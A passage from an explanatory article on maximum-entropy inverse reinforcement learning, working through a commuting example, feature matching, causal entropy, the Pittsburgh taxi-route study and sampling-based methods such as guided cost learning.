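# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with high-dimensional observations: feature matching, deep feature extractors and overfitting

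## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, according to how well it serves the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the algorithm is given the behaviour, usually as recordings of a person or program doing the task competently, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter aerobatics and the prediction of taxi routes among IRL's early applications.

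The approach is appealing because people can often do a task whose reward they could not write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of driving. A good driver constantly balances speed, distance and comfort, but would struggle to say how much weight to give each. Course slides from Brown University (2024) make the same point by asking students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

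According to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most popular version of IRL is based on the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means preferring the least committed explanation that fits the data. This method works well when someone has reduced the task to a few relevant quantities, but much less well on raw input such as camera images.

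### A commute as a decision problem

A driver who commutes from home to an office can take the river road to a toll bridge or the hill road to a roundabout. One more stretch of road leads from either place to the office. A *state* describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next; here it is the junction where the car stands. An *action* is a choice open to the driver in that state, here which road to take. *Transitions* give the probability of each next state after each action. Most roads always lead to the same place, but taking a road that the police close one morning in twenty gets the car to the next junction with probability 0.95 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.05.

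A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Examples are "at home, always take the river road" and "at home, toss a coin to choose the road". Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of the demonstrator, the person or program whose behaviour the algorithm learns from.

The *reward* scores each step. Suppose the driver loses one point per minute and three more for the toll, and that each half of the river route takes ten minutes and each half of the hill route fifteen. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A trajectory with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has the *return* r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9 and every road open, the river route has a return of −10 + 0.9 × (−13) = −21.7 and the hill route −15 + 0.9 × (−15) = −28.5, so the river route is better.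 The *value* of a policy is its average return, and a policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value. States, actions, transitions, reward and discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*, the model that most IRL work assumes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

### The inverse problem

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for processes of this kind as extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the commute example, the algorithm is given the road map and the driver's choice of the river road, and has to infer what the driver wants. Ng and Russell treated an easy case, in which the algorithm is given the demonstrator's entire policy and can assign a separate reward to each of a finite number of states. They also treated state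 spaces too large to list, where the reward has to be a weighted sum of given functions, and the case where the algorithm is given only a finite set of trajectories, which covers nearly all work with real recordings.

*Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) reports exactly which rewards fit the demonstrations in the easy version of the problem. The actions are numbered so that the demonstrated one comes first in every state. P₁ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated action, Pₐ is the matrix under another action a, I is the identity matrix, γ is the discount factor, and R is the vector of rewards, one per state. The values of the states under the demonstrated policy are then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, and the policy is optimal exactly when (P₁ − Pₐ)V ≥ 0 for every alternative a. This means that the demonstrated action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable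 as those that any other action leads to.

Many rewards pass this test. If R is zero everywhere, V is zero too, so the condition holds whatever the demonstrator did. More plausible rewards also pass. The commuter may want to save time, like looking at the water, or own shares in the toll company, and each of these motives makes the river road optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used rules of thumb to choose among the rewards. They preferred rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next-best one by a wide margin, and among those they preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Maximum entropy came later and breaks the tie differently.

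### Copying the actions instead

A simpler way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's recorded action from the recorded state, without using a reward. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the contrast with inverse reinforcement learning as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert acts that way.

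Cloning takes little computation, and it may be enough where the demonstrations cover the situations that matter. But it is not robust outside the states in the training data, and this gets worse when the environment changes, according to slides from Brown University. The commuter never drove to the hill roundabout, so a cloned policy has no recorded action to copy there. If the city closes the bridge, the cloned policy still heads for the river. A planner that has the reward (a point per minute, three per toll) can redo the calculation on the new map and take the hill road. This is why Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy unusable but leave the reward as good as it was.

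The other argument for IRL over cloning is that demonstrators are imperfect. Suppose the commuter, half asleep, takes the hill road one morning in five. A faithful clone does so too. An IRL method can instead allow for error. The version that Gleave and Toyer present models the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomising, so it treats poor choices as random mistakes. An algorithm that then optimises the inferred reward takes the river road every morning. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, count this possibility of outdoing the demonstrator as a key advantage over earlier methods. It depends on the mistakes looking random. A commuter who avoids the bridge every day out of a groundless fear of heights will look like someone who prefers hills, and the inferred reward will probably include that preference.

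Both arguments also depend on the algorithm having found the right reward, or one close enough, and a wrong reward transfers to new situations just as readily as a right one.

### States, observations and dimensions

The junction where the car stands is a state. The picture from a camera behind the windscreen is an *observation*, the raw data from a sensor. The same junction looks different at noon and in the rain, and two different junctions look nearly the same in thick fog. Robotics engineers have traditionally used software to estimate the state from observations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that process signals from cameras and laser scanners into information about nearby objects and shapes, then combine that information over time into an estimate of the state. It also describes a recent shift towards end-to-end systems,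 in which a learned model maps sensor input directly to actions and need not estimate the state separately. An IRL algorithm that works on raw input also has no separate state estimate, so it has to learn its reward directly from the pixels.

An observation is *high-dimensional* when it consists of many numbers. Tucker and colleagues report that a simulated humanoid robot, one of the harder standard tests in continuous control, has a state of 376 numbers, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. For an Atari video game, they treat the pixels of four successive greyscale frames as the state. Even after standard preprocessing shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 pixels, this gives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, about 75 times as many as for the humanoid. If each pixel can take 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has almost 68,000 digits.

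Hardly any of this variety matters to the game. Tucker and colleagues point out that in Pong, the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles and the two scores are enough, which is about ten numbers. A person sees these immediately, but when an algorithm receives 28,224 brightness values, the input doesn't indicate which ones belong to the ball.

### Features, overfitting and the cost of a wrong reward

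A *feature* is a number computed from a state or observation, such as distance to an obstacle or minutes spent on a stretch of road. Features let an algorithm ignore most of its input. A *linear reward* is a sum of fixed features φ, each multiplied by a weight w, so R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ. The commuter's reward has this form, with a weight of −1 on minutes and −3 on tolls. Given those two features, an IRL algorithm only needs to find the two weights. The helicopter work that Arora and Doshi cite used 24 features.

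Learning a reward from features assumes that states with similar features should have similar rewards, as *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) states explicitly. This assumption allows the learned reward to extend to states that no demonstration visited, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the choice of features. If a commuter hates turning across oncoming traffic and no feature counts such turns, no setting of the weights can express that dislike.

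A *feature extractor* is a function that turns a raw observation into features. Engineers can write one by hand, usually with scene segmentation software and manually defined distance measures, according to Wulfmeier and colleagues. They can also train a neural network to learn the features from data. Then they don't have to guess in advance what the demonstrator cares about, but they lose the protection against overfitting that a short list of sensible features gives.

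Limiting the reward to a few features protects against *overfitting*, in which the reward fits accidental details of the demonstrations and fails on new data. Suppose a camera recorded a commute on three wet mornings. A reward that depends only on minutes and tolls cannot depend on the weather. A reward that depends on every pixel can be high for shiny tarmac, and it may fit those three recordings as well as the true reward does. One check, which Arora and Doshi describe, is to withhold a few demonstrations during learning and see whether the learned policy agrees with them. The check works only to the extent that the withheld recordings differ from the rest, so a fourth wet morning would not reveal that the reward depends on shiny tarmac.

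Researchers therefore also want to measure how good the learned reward itself is. They usually use the *expected value difference*, the amount of true reward lost by acting optimally for the learned reward instead of the true one. It equals V(π\*) − V(π̂), where π\* is optimal for the true reward, π̂ is optimal for the learned reward, and both values are computed with the true reward. Arora and Doshi discuss a closely related measure called inverse learning error. They explain that comparing the learned reward's numbers with the true ones is of little use, because rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not the optimal policy. Counting the states where two policies differ is not much better, since a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the whole task.

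Suppose an algorithm infers that the commuter likes the river. On the original map, its learned policy takes the river road, as the true optimum does, so the expected value difference is zero. If the city then opens a free tunnel that takes six minutes for each half of the trip, the best available return rises to −6 + 0.9 × (−6) = −11.4, the learned policy's return stays at −21.7, and the difference becomes 10.3. Because the difference for the same wrong reward depends on the map, a reported figure means little unless the map is known. Computing the difference also requires the true reward, which mostly confines the measure to tasks whose reward the researchers wrote themselves.

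### Where high dimensions bite

Most IRL methods follow a loop that Arora and Doshi present as a template. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, computes the optimal behaviour for it, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats. Maximum-entropy IRL compares how often the learner's policy would visit each state, or how much of each feature it would accumulate, with the same quantities for the demonstrator.

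To compute the learner's visits, the algorithm must solve a decision problem again on every pass through the loop. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components in the state description, so methods that list every state become infeasible for descriptions much smaller than images. The algorithm estimates the demonstrator's visits by averaging over recordings, but any practical set of recordings covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. Tucker and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning needs millions of frames of experience to learn a video game, and that collecting so many from human players would be slow and prohibitively expensive. Even with accurate estimates of both sets of visits, the algorithm must still distinguish between rewards that fit them equally well. A reward that can depend on 28,224 numbers has far more ways to fit a handful of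 demonstrations than one that depends on minutes and tolls.

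## Matching feature counts and choosing the maximum-entropy policy

Abbeel and Ng published the feature-matching part of maximum-entropy IRL in 2004, four years before the entropy part appeared. Because many rewards explain the same behaviour, they looked for a policy that would earn as much as the demonstrator under the true reward, without trying to identify that reward. They showed that matching the demonstrator's feature counts is enough to find such a policy.

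### Equal counts earn equal reward

The argument starts from a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s). Because the weights are the same at every step, a trajectory's return, w·φ(s₀) + γw·φ(s₁) + γ²w·φ(s₂) + …, equals w·(φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …). The value of a policy π is its average return, w·μ(π), where μ(π) is the average of the sum in brackets over all the trajectories π might produce. The entries of μ(π) are the policy's *feature counts*, the average discounted total of each feature along a trajectory.

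The commuter's river route accumulates 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 discounted minutes and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 discounted tolls. With weights of −1 and −3, the return is −19 − 2.7 = −21.7, as in the step-by-step calculation.

A policy's value is w times its feature counts, so a learner whose policy has the same feature counts as the demonstrator's gets the same value for every w and doesn't need to know w. For example, a commuter who takes the hill road one morning in five averages 20.9 minutes and 0.72 tolls. If a toll is as bad as three minutes, the commuter and a learner with the same counts both earn −23.06. If the toll weight is −20 instead, both earn −35.3.

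An approximate match also works. If the two lists of counts are within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the learner's and demonstrator's values differ by at most ε. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, but the learner will only perform about as well as the demonstrator does on average.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the right features. Abbeel and Ng take the true reward to be a weighted sum of features known in advance. In one test, they divided a 128 by 128 grid into 64 square regions, used one feature per region, and generated a true reward that depended only on the region, which guaranteed that the features were right. They also considered features that are slightly wrong. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by at most e in any state, the learner's extra loss is at most proportional to e. The constant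 can be large because the error can recur at every step. Each policy's value can be off by e/(1 − γ), and the gap between two policies by twice that, which is 200e at the discount factor they used on the grid, γ = 0.99.

Images have no obvious list of features. An engineer could treat every pixel as a feature, but matching feature counts would then mean matching the average image, and a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses is a poor way to express rewards. In Pong, such a sum can reward brightness in one corner of the screen, but it can't reward the ball for being close to the paddle regardless of where the two are.

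### Too many policies match

Even with the right features, more than one policy can match the commuter's feature counts. Suppose the commuter changes jobs and can take three routes to the new office, which pass zero, one and two toll gates. The routes take equally long, there is no discounting, and the number of tolls is the only feature. The commuter's recorded mornings average 0.5 tolls. A learner can match this average by splitting its mornings evenly between the toll-free route and the one-toll route. It can also take the toll-free route three times in four and the two-toll route otherwise, or use any blend of these two policies.

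Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has no rule for choosing among them. It collects policies, each optimal for a different guess at the weights, until some mixture of them comes close enough to the demonstrator's counts. It picks the first policy at random. If it starts with the one-toll route, it next finds the toll-free route and ends with an even mixture of the two. If it starts with either of the other routes, it ends with the three-to-one mixture, in which the learner avoids tolls on most days but pays as many as possible on the rest.

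Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out this ambiguity and proposed resolving it by choosing, from all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's counts, the one with the highest *entropy*. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes, and it is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. The even mixture of two routes has an entropy of 0.69 and the three-to-one mixture 0.56. The matching distribution with the highest entropy, 0.90, uses all three routes. They prefer it because any other matching distribution favours some trajectories over others in ways that the feature counts don't justify.

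Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal defence, which treats prediction as a game. The forecaster announces probabilities, and an adversary picks the true distribution from among those that match the counts. The forecaster's score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. The maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest worst-case expected loss. In the toll example, its expected loss is 0.90 whichever matching distribution is the true one. A forecaster who announced the even mixture would have an infinite loss if the commuter took the two-toll route, because that mixture gives the route zero probability.

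This is a good reason to hedge when only the counts are known, but it is not evidence that people behave this way. Demonstrations often contain information that the counts leave out. A commuter who pays 0, 0, 1 and 1 tolls over four mornings has the same average as one who pays 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the method gives both the same policy. That policy takes the two-toll route about 12% of the time, although the first commuter never took it. If that difference matters, the engineer has to add a feature that captures it.

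### From the constraint to a reward

The problem is now to choose a probability p(τ) for every trajectory τ so as to maximise −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ), subject to two constraints. The learner's counts must match, so Σ p(τ)f(τ) = f̃, where f(τ) holds the feature counts of one trajectory and f̃ is the demonstrator's average. And the probabilities must add up to one. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with an adjustable price, called a multiplier:

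L = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ)f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ p(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(τ) is zero, so −ln p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0. Solving for p(τ) gives a constant times exp(w·f(τ)), and the constant has to be whatever makes the total one:

p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ))

The sum Z(w), which runs over all possible trajectories, is the *partition function*.

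The multipliers w act as the weights of a linear reward, although the derivation did not assume one, and w·f(τ) is the trajectory's return under that reward. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, note that the linear form follows from the matching constraint. Two trajectories with equal return are equally probable, and each additional unit of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72.

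With x = exp(w), the three routes in the toll example have probabilities 1/Z, x/Z and x²/Z, where Z = 1 + x + x². The average number of tolls is (x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²), and setting this to 0.5 gives 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x ≈ 0.434, so the weight on a toll is ln 0.434 ≈ −0.83. The route probabilities are about 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12.

The degenerate solutions that concerned Ng and Russell no longer fit the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere gives each route a probability of one third and an average of one toll, twice the commuter's average. Doubling the weight to −1.67 keeps the toll-free route the best but lowers the predicted average to 0.21 tolls. The size of the weights now measures how consistently the demonstrator follows them. Some ambiguity remains, because the constraint fixes a distribution over trajectories and several sets of weights can produce the same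 distribution. If a second feature recorded the money spent on tolls, and this was always proportional to the number of tolls, the data would determine only the combined effect of the two weights.

### The same answer from maximum likelihood

A statistician could reach these weights without mentioning entropy. Assume that the demonstrator produces trajectories with probability exp(w·f(τ))/Z(w), and look for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The average log probability of the recordings is w·f̃ − ln Z(w). The derivative of the first term with respect to w is f̃, the demonstrator's counts. The derivative of ln Z(w) is Σ p(τ)f(τ), the learner's counts. So the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

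demonstrator's counts − learner's counts

and it vanishes exactly when the counts match. When transitions are deterministic, Ziebart and colleagues note, this objective has no false summits, so an algorithm that keeps climbing will reach the best fit.

In the toll example, the weight starts at 0. The learner averages 1 toll, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and adding the full gradient moves the weight to −0.5. The learner now averages 0.68 tolls, so the second step moves the weight by −0.18 to −0.68. The third step moves it to −0.76, and the steps shrink as the weight approaches −0.83.

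A problem of realistic size has too many trajectories to sum over, so Ziebart and colleagues group the sum by state. The learner's feature counts equal Σ Dₛφ(s), where Dₛ is the *visitation frequency* of state s, the expected number of times the policy visits s. They compute these frequencies with a recursion that goes through every state, which is possible for a road map but not for images.

An engineer who doesn't know which features matter can give each state its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The feature counts are then the state visitation frequencies. The gradient for state s is the demonstrator's visits to s minus the learner's, so each update raises the reward of states the learner visits too rarely and lowers the reward of those it visits too often. However, this requires as many weights as states, and nothing learned about one state carries over to another.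 A finite set of recordings can also push weights to extremes. For example, if each toll route has its own indicator and the four mornings have 0, 0, 1 and 1 tolls, the target for the two-toll route is zero visits. Because exp(w) is never zero, the best-fitting weight for that route is minus infinity.

The likelihood version does not require the reward to be linear. Gleave and Toyer point out that an arbitrary function, such as a neural network, can replace w·φ(s). The gradient has the same form, except that the derivatives of the reward with respect to the network's parameters replace the features. The feature-matching justification no longer applies, so a deep reward network lacks Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner will do as well as the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer add that the method still appears to work well in practice.

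Economists developed nearly the same model from different assumptions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust survey a tradition, begun in the 1980s, which assumes that people choose optimally but respond to things the researcher can't see. The commuter's reward for each road is the measured part plus a random shock, such as a craving for coffee sold along the way. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in maximum-entropy IRL. An analyst therefore can't tell from the formula whether a surprising choice was a mistake or had a reason that no feature recorded. This matters to anyone who plans to optimise the learned reward and discard the "mistakes".

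### When luck plays a part

So far the driver has chosen the whole trajectory. When transitions are random, the driver chooses only the actions, and the resulting states depend partly on chance. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled this approximately by multiplying exp(w·f(τ)) by the probability of each transition along the trajectory, assuming that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

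Gleave and Toyer show how this can fail with an example called RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A safe path takes two steps and always reaches it. A shortcut takes one step but reaches the goal only half the time, and otherwise leads to a state with a reward of −100. The agent receives each reward once, when it enters the state, and the discount factor is 0.2, so later rewards count for much less. The safe path is then worth 0.2, while the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 on average.

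The 2008 formula gives the safe trajectory a weight of exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22, the lucky shortcut ½ × exp(1) ≈ 1.36, and the unlucky shortcut ½ × exp(−100), which is almost zero. Dividing by the total, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut and be lucky 53% of the time, and will almost never have the accident. No policy can produce these probabilities, because the shortcut leads to the accident half the time. The formula in effect treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 subtracted from its return. With the rewards counted this way, the lucky shortcut gets more weight than the safe trajectory whenever the discount factor is below about 0.31.

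An algorithm that fits this model to a careful demonstrator will infer the wrong reward. The model already gives the accident a probability of almost zero, so lowering the accident's reward from −100 to −1,000 does not help explain why the demonstrator avoided the shortcut. The algorithm has to distort some other part of the reward instead.

The problem arises from measuring the entropy of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer split this entropy into the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total therefore favours actions with uncertain outcomes, so the shortcut earns a bonus of 0.69 for a coin toss that the agent does not control. *Causal entropy* includes only the entropy of the agent's actions. It is the average of −ln π(a₀|s₀) − γ ln π(a₁|s₁) − …, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. *Maximum Entropy Inverse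 Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to large populations of interacting agents, explains that the entropy is called "causal" because each action depends only on past states, never on future ones.

Maximising causal entropy under the same matching constraint leads to a policy defined by two equations:

Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the next states)

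V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions a

The probability of action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The calculation takes an ordinary average over random outcomes and uses exponentials only for the agent's choices, so the policy no longer treats a lucky outcome as something the agent can choose. In RiskyPath, Q is −49.5 for the shortcut and 0.2 for the safe path, so the agent takes the shortcut with probability below one in 10²¹. The gradient is still the demonstrator's feature counts minus the learner's. If every transition is deterministic, the two kinds of entropy are equal and the policy gives each trajectory τ the probability exp(w·f(τ))/Z(w).

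Gleave and Toyer conclude that causal entropy is the right choice wherever transitions are random. Yet the methods they describe for problems with too many states to list, including two with neural-network rewards, assume deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, these methods may fail as in the RiskyPath example.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Road navigation is an easier test, because a driver who turns left almost always ends up on the road to the left. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS to record 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403.

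Their model of the road network had more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions. The reward depended on only 22 features, which recorded a path's mileage by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes, and how many times the driver went straight or made each kind of turn. The same weights applied to all destinations. To save time, the researchers compared each recorded path only with a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

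They compared the result with three alternatives. The simplest predicts the route with the shortest expected travel time. Maximum margin planning searches for weights under which the demonstrated path scores better than every other path by a margin, and predicts a single best path without probabilities. The action-based model, used in earlier work on Bayesian IRL, assigns probabilities to the turns at each junction according to the cost of the best remaining route after each turn.

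The action-based model has a flaw that the maximum-entropy distribution avoids. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. At A the driver has two equally good options, so the action-based model gives the separate path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. These probabilities can change for the journey back, even though the roads are the same. The maximum-entropy distribution gives each path a probability of one third in both directions.

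Each method had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination:

| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of distance correct | Average log probability of the real path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
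| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and the researchers report that the differences are statistically significant at the 1% level. Most of the improvement in distance comes from learning weights instead of assuming that drivers minimise time, and maximum entropy adds only about one percentage point to the best rival. The gain in log probability is more impressive, since a difference of 1.06 means that the model made the real path almost three times as probable, on a geometric average, as the action-based model did. This fits the method's aim of getting the whole distribution right and not only its peak. The model got an average of 78.79% of the distance right, not nearly 80% of paths, as Rawat and Rust describe it. By the stricter measure, it got 53% of trips right.

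A program can also use probabilities to infer a driver's destination from part of a route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same kind of taxi data to predict the driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of an unfinished trip.

The study shows that a large number of states need not be an obstacle. Its 300,000 road segments caused no difficulty because the map was known, the recursion could visit every segment, and only 22 weights had to be estimated from about 1,850 trips. Ziebart and colleagues described their feature space as small and planned to add the time of day, the weather and features of individual roads. These additions might explain why drivers avoid one street at rush hour or a steep one in winter. Work on Google Maps has since gone much further, fitting a route-preference function with 360 million parameters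 using 110 million trips, according to Rawat and Rust.

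## Computing the learner's visits when states cannot be listed

The demonstrator's feature counts stay fixed during maximum-entropy IRL, but the algorithm must recompute the learner's counts each time it changes the reward weights.

### The backward and forward passes

On a small map, two passes through the states give the learner's visit counts exactly. The first, a backward pass also known as soft value iteration, solves the causal-entropy equations for Q and V one time step at a time from last to first, with V set to zero after the last step. This gives the policy πₜ(a|s) for the current reward.

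The forward pass spreads probability through the states under that policy. With D₀(s) for the probability of starting in s, and T(s′|s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, it computes

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a|s) T(s′|s, a)

summed over all states s and actions a. Adding up γᵗDₜ(s) over time gives the visitation frequency of s, and multiplying the frequencies by the features gives the learner's feature counts. If a feature belongs to an action, such as minutes on a road, the algorithm also multiplies by the probability of that action.

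Suppose the current guess at the commuter's reward is −0.1 per minute and −0.3 per toll. The backward pass gives V = −1.3 at the toll bridge and −1.5 at the roundabout. At home, Q is −1 + 0.9 × (−1.3) = −2.17 for the river road and −1.5 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −2.85 for the hill road, so the policy takes the river road with probability 0.66. The forward pass puts probability 0.66 on the bridge and 0.34 on the roundabout, which gives an expected 22.2 discounted minutes and 0.60 discounted tolls. A commuter who takes the hill road one morning in five averages 20.9 discounted minutes and 0.72 discounted tolls. Subtracting the policy's totals from the commuter's gives a gradient of −1.3 for minutes and +0.12 for tolls, so the next guess penalizes minutes more and tolls less.

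Every gradient step requires new passes over the states. With S states, A actions and H time steps, each pass handles every combination of state, action and next state once per time step, which takes about H × S² × A operations. If an action has at most b possible outcomes, this falls to H × S × A × b. The Pittsburgh road map had 900,000 actions in total and almost no randomness, so a full pass would take roughly 900,000 operations per time step.

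In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the algorithms Ziebart and colleagues published only approximate the visit probabilities, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Their exact algorithm for the 2008 model passes partial sums of the partition function from state to state, adding up for each state the weight of every trajectory that could lead there and every trajectory that could follow. It learned better rewards than the approximate versions. If the demonstrations differ in length, its basic form takes time proportional to the square of the longest demonstration's length, but a padding trick makes the time linear in that length.

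### Why the passes fail on images

Both passes loop over a list of states and use a table of transition probabilities, and neither is available when the states are images. The number of possible Atari inputs has almost 68,000 digits, and the algorithm would have to store a V for each input. The table would have to give the probability of every possible next image after every image and action. A video game's code can produce the next frame but doesn't contain this table, and nobody can write one for a camera on a real road.

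The learner's visits can still be computed when observations are pixels, as long as the states can be listed. Gleave and Toyer mention that the deep reward network of Wulfmeier and colleagues learned rewards in gridworlds from pixel observations. A gridworld has few cells, so the passes can loop over all of them while the network computes each cell's reward from its image.

An engineer could estimate the transition table from data, but errors in it can ruin the learned reward. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) tested this approach on a 50 by 50 grid where moves failed 30% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL with a learned transition model missed the high reward at the goal, and the resulting policy had an average return of zero.

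### Reweighting random trajectories

Boularias and colleagues proposed doing without the model. Their method, relative entropy IRL, looks for the trajectory distribution P that stays as close as possible to a baseline distribution B while matching the demonstrator's feature counts to within a tolerance. It measures closeness by the relative entropy Σ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/B(τ)), and the solution is

P(τ) = B(τ) exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

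The baseline probability B(τ) is a product of two parts. One part contains the transition probabilities, which nobody knows, and the other, U(τ), contains the baseline policy's action probabilities. The algorithm records trajectories by running some sampling policy π. It then estimates the learner's feature counts with a weighted average, Σ ω(τ)f(τ) / Σ ω(τ), where

ω(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) × U(τ) / π(τ)

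and π(τ) is the product of the sampling policy's action probabilities. This is importance sampling, which corrects for drawing trajectories from the wrong distribution by giving more weight to those that the right one favours. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel. The algorithm never needs the table, only the ability to run a policy and record what happens.

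Snoswell and colleagues show that, with a uniform baseline policy and trajectories of equal length, this becomes the 2008 maximum-entropy model. It therefore overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes, as that model does.

On the grid where the learned transition model failed, Boularias and colleagues recovered a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories. They also taught a simulated robot the ball-in-a-cup game, in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. With ten recorded human throws, the method reached a 100% success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories. The setup made the task much easier, though, because the reward was linear in 290 hand-made features, including one that indicated whether the ball was in the cup, and the policy search started from human throws that the researchers had altered slightly so that the ball missed.

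The weakness is that the sampling policy stays fixed as the reward changes. For example, if one of a million possible trajectories has exp(return) equal to a million and the rest have exp(return) equal to 1, the partition function Z is about two million and the learner should take the good trajectory about half the time. An algorithm that draws 100 trajectories at random will miss the good one in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and estimate Z at one million. In the remaining run, it will estimate Z at about ten billion. The estimate is therefore correct on average over many runs but far off in each one.

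In general, if q(τ) is the probability of sampling τ and M is the number of samples, the variance of the estimate is

(1/M) × (Σ exp(2R(τ))/q(τ) − Z²)

where R(τ) is the trajectory's return. A trajectory with a high return and a tiny q(τ) makes this enormous. The effect on learning is worse than noise. If the demonstrator takes the good trajectory half the time, the reward is already right, but the samples suggest that the learner never goes there. The algorithm then keeps raising a reward that needs no raising. Longer tasks make this more likely, because a random policy has to guess right at every step.

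### Moving the samples towards good trajectories

The variance formula also points to a remedy. If q(τ) is proportional to exp(R(τ)), every sample gives exactly Z and the variance is zero. That ideal sampler is the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward, which is what the algorithm was trying to find in the first place. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach it gradually. They write costs instead of rewards, but in terms of rewards their objective is the average return of the demonstrations minus an estimate of ln Z:

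ln Z ≈ ln( (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ) )

The robot runs its current controller a few times (five in the simulated tests) and adds the trajectories to a pool. The algorithm updates a reward network using the whole pool, improves the controller a little for the new reward, and repeats. Policy learning is the outer loop and reward learning the inner one, so the algorithm never has to solve the whole planning problem for a reward it is about to change. Because the pool mixes samples from many controllers, q(τ) is the average of the probabilities of τ under those controllers.

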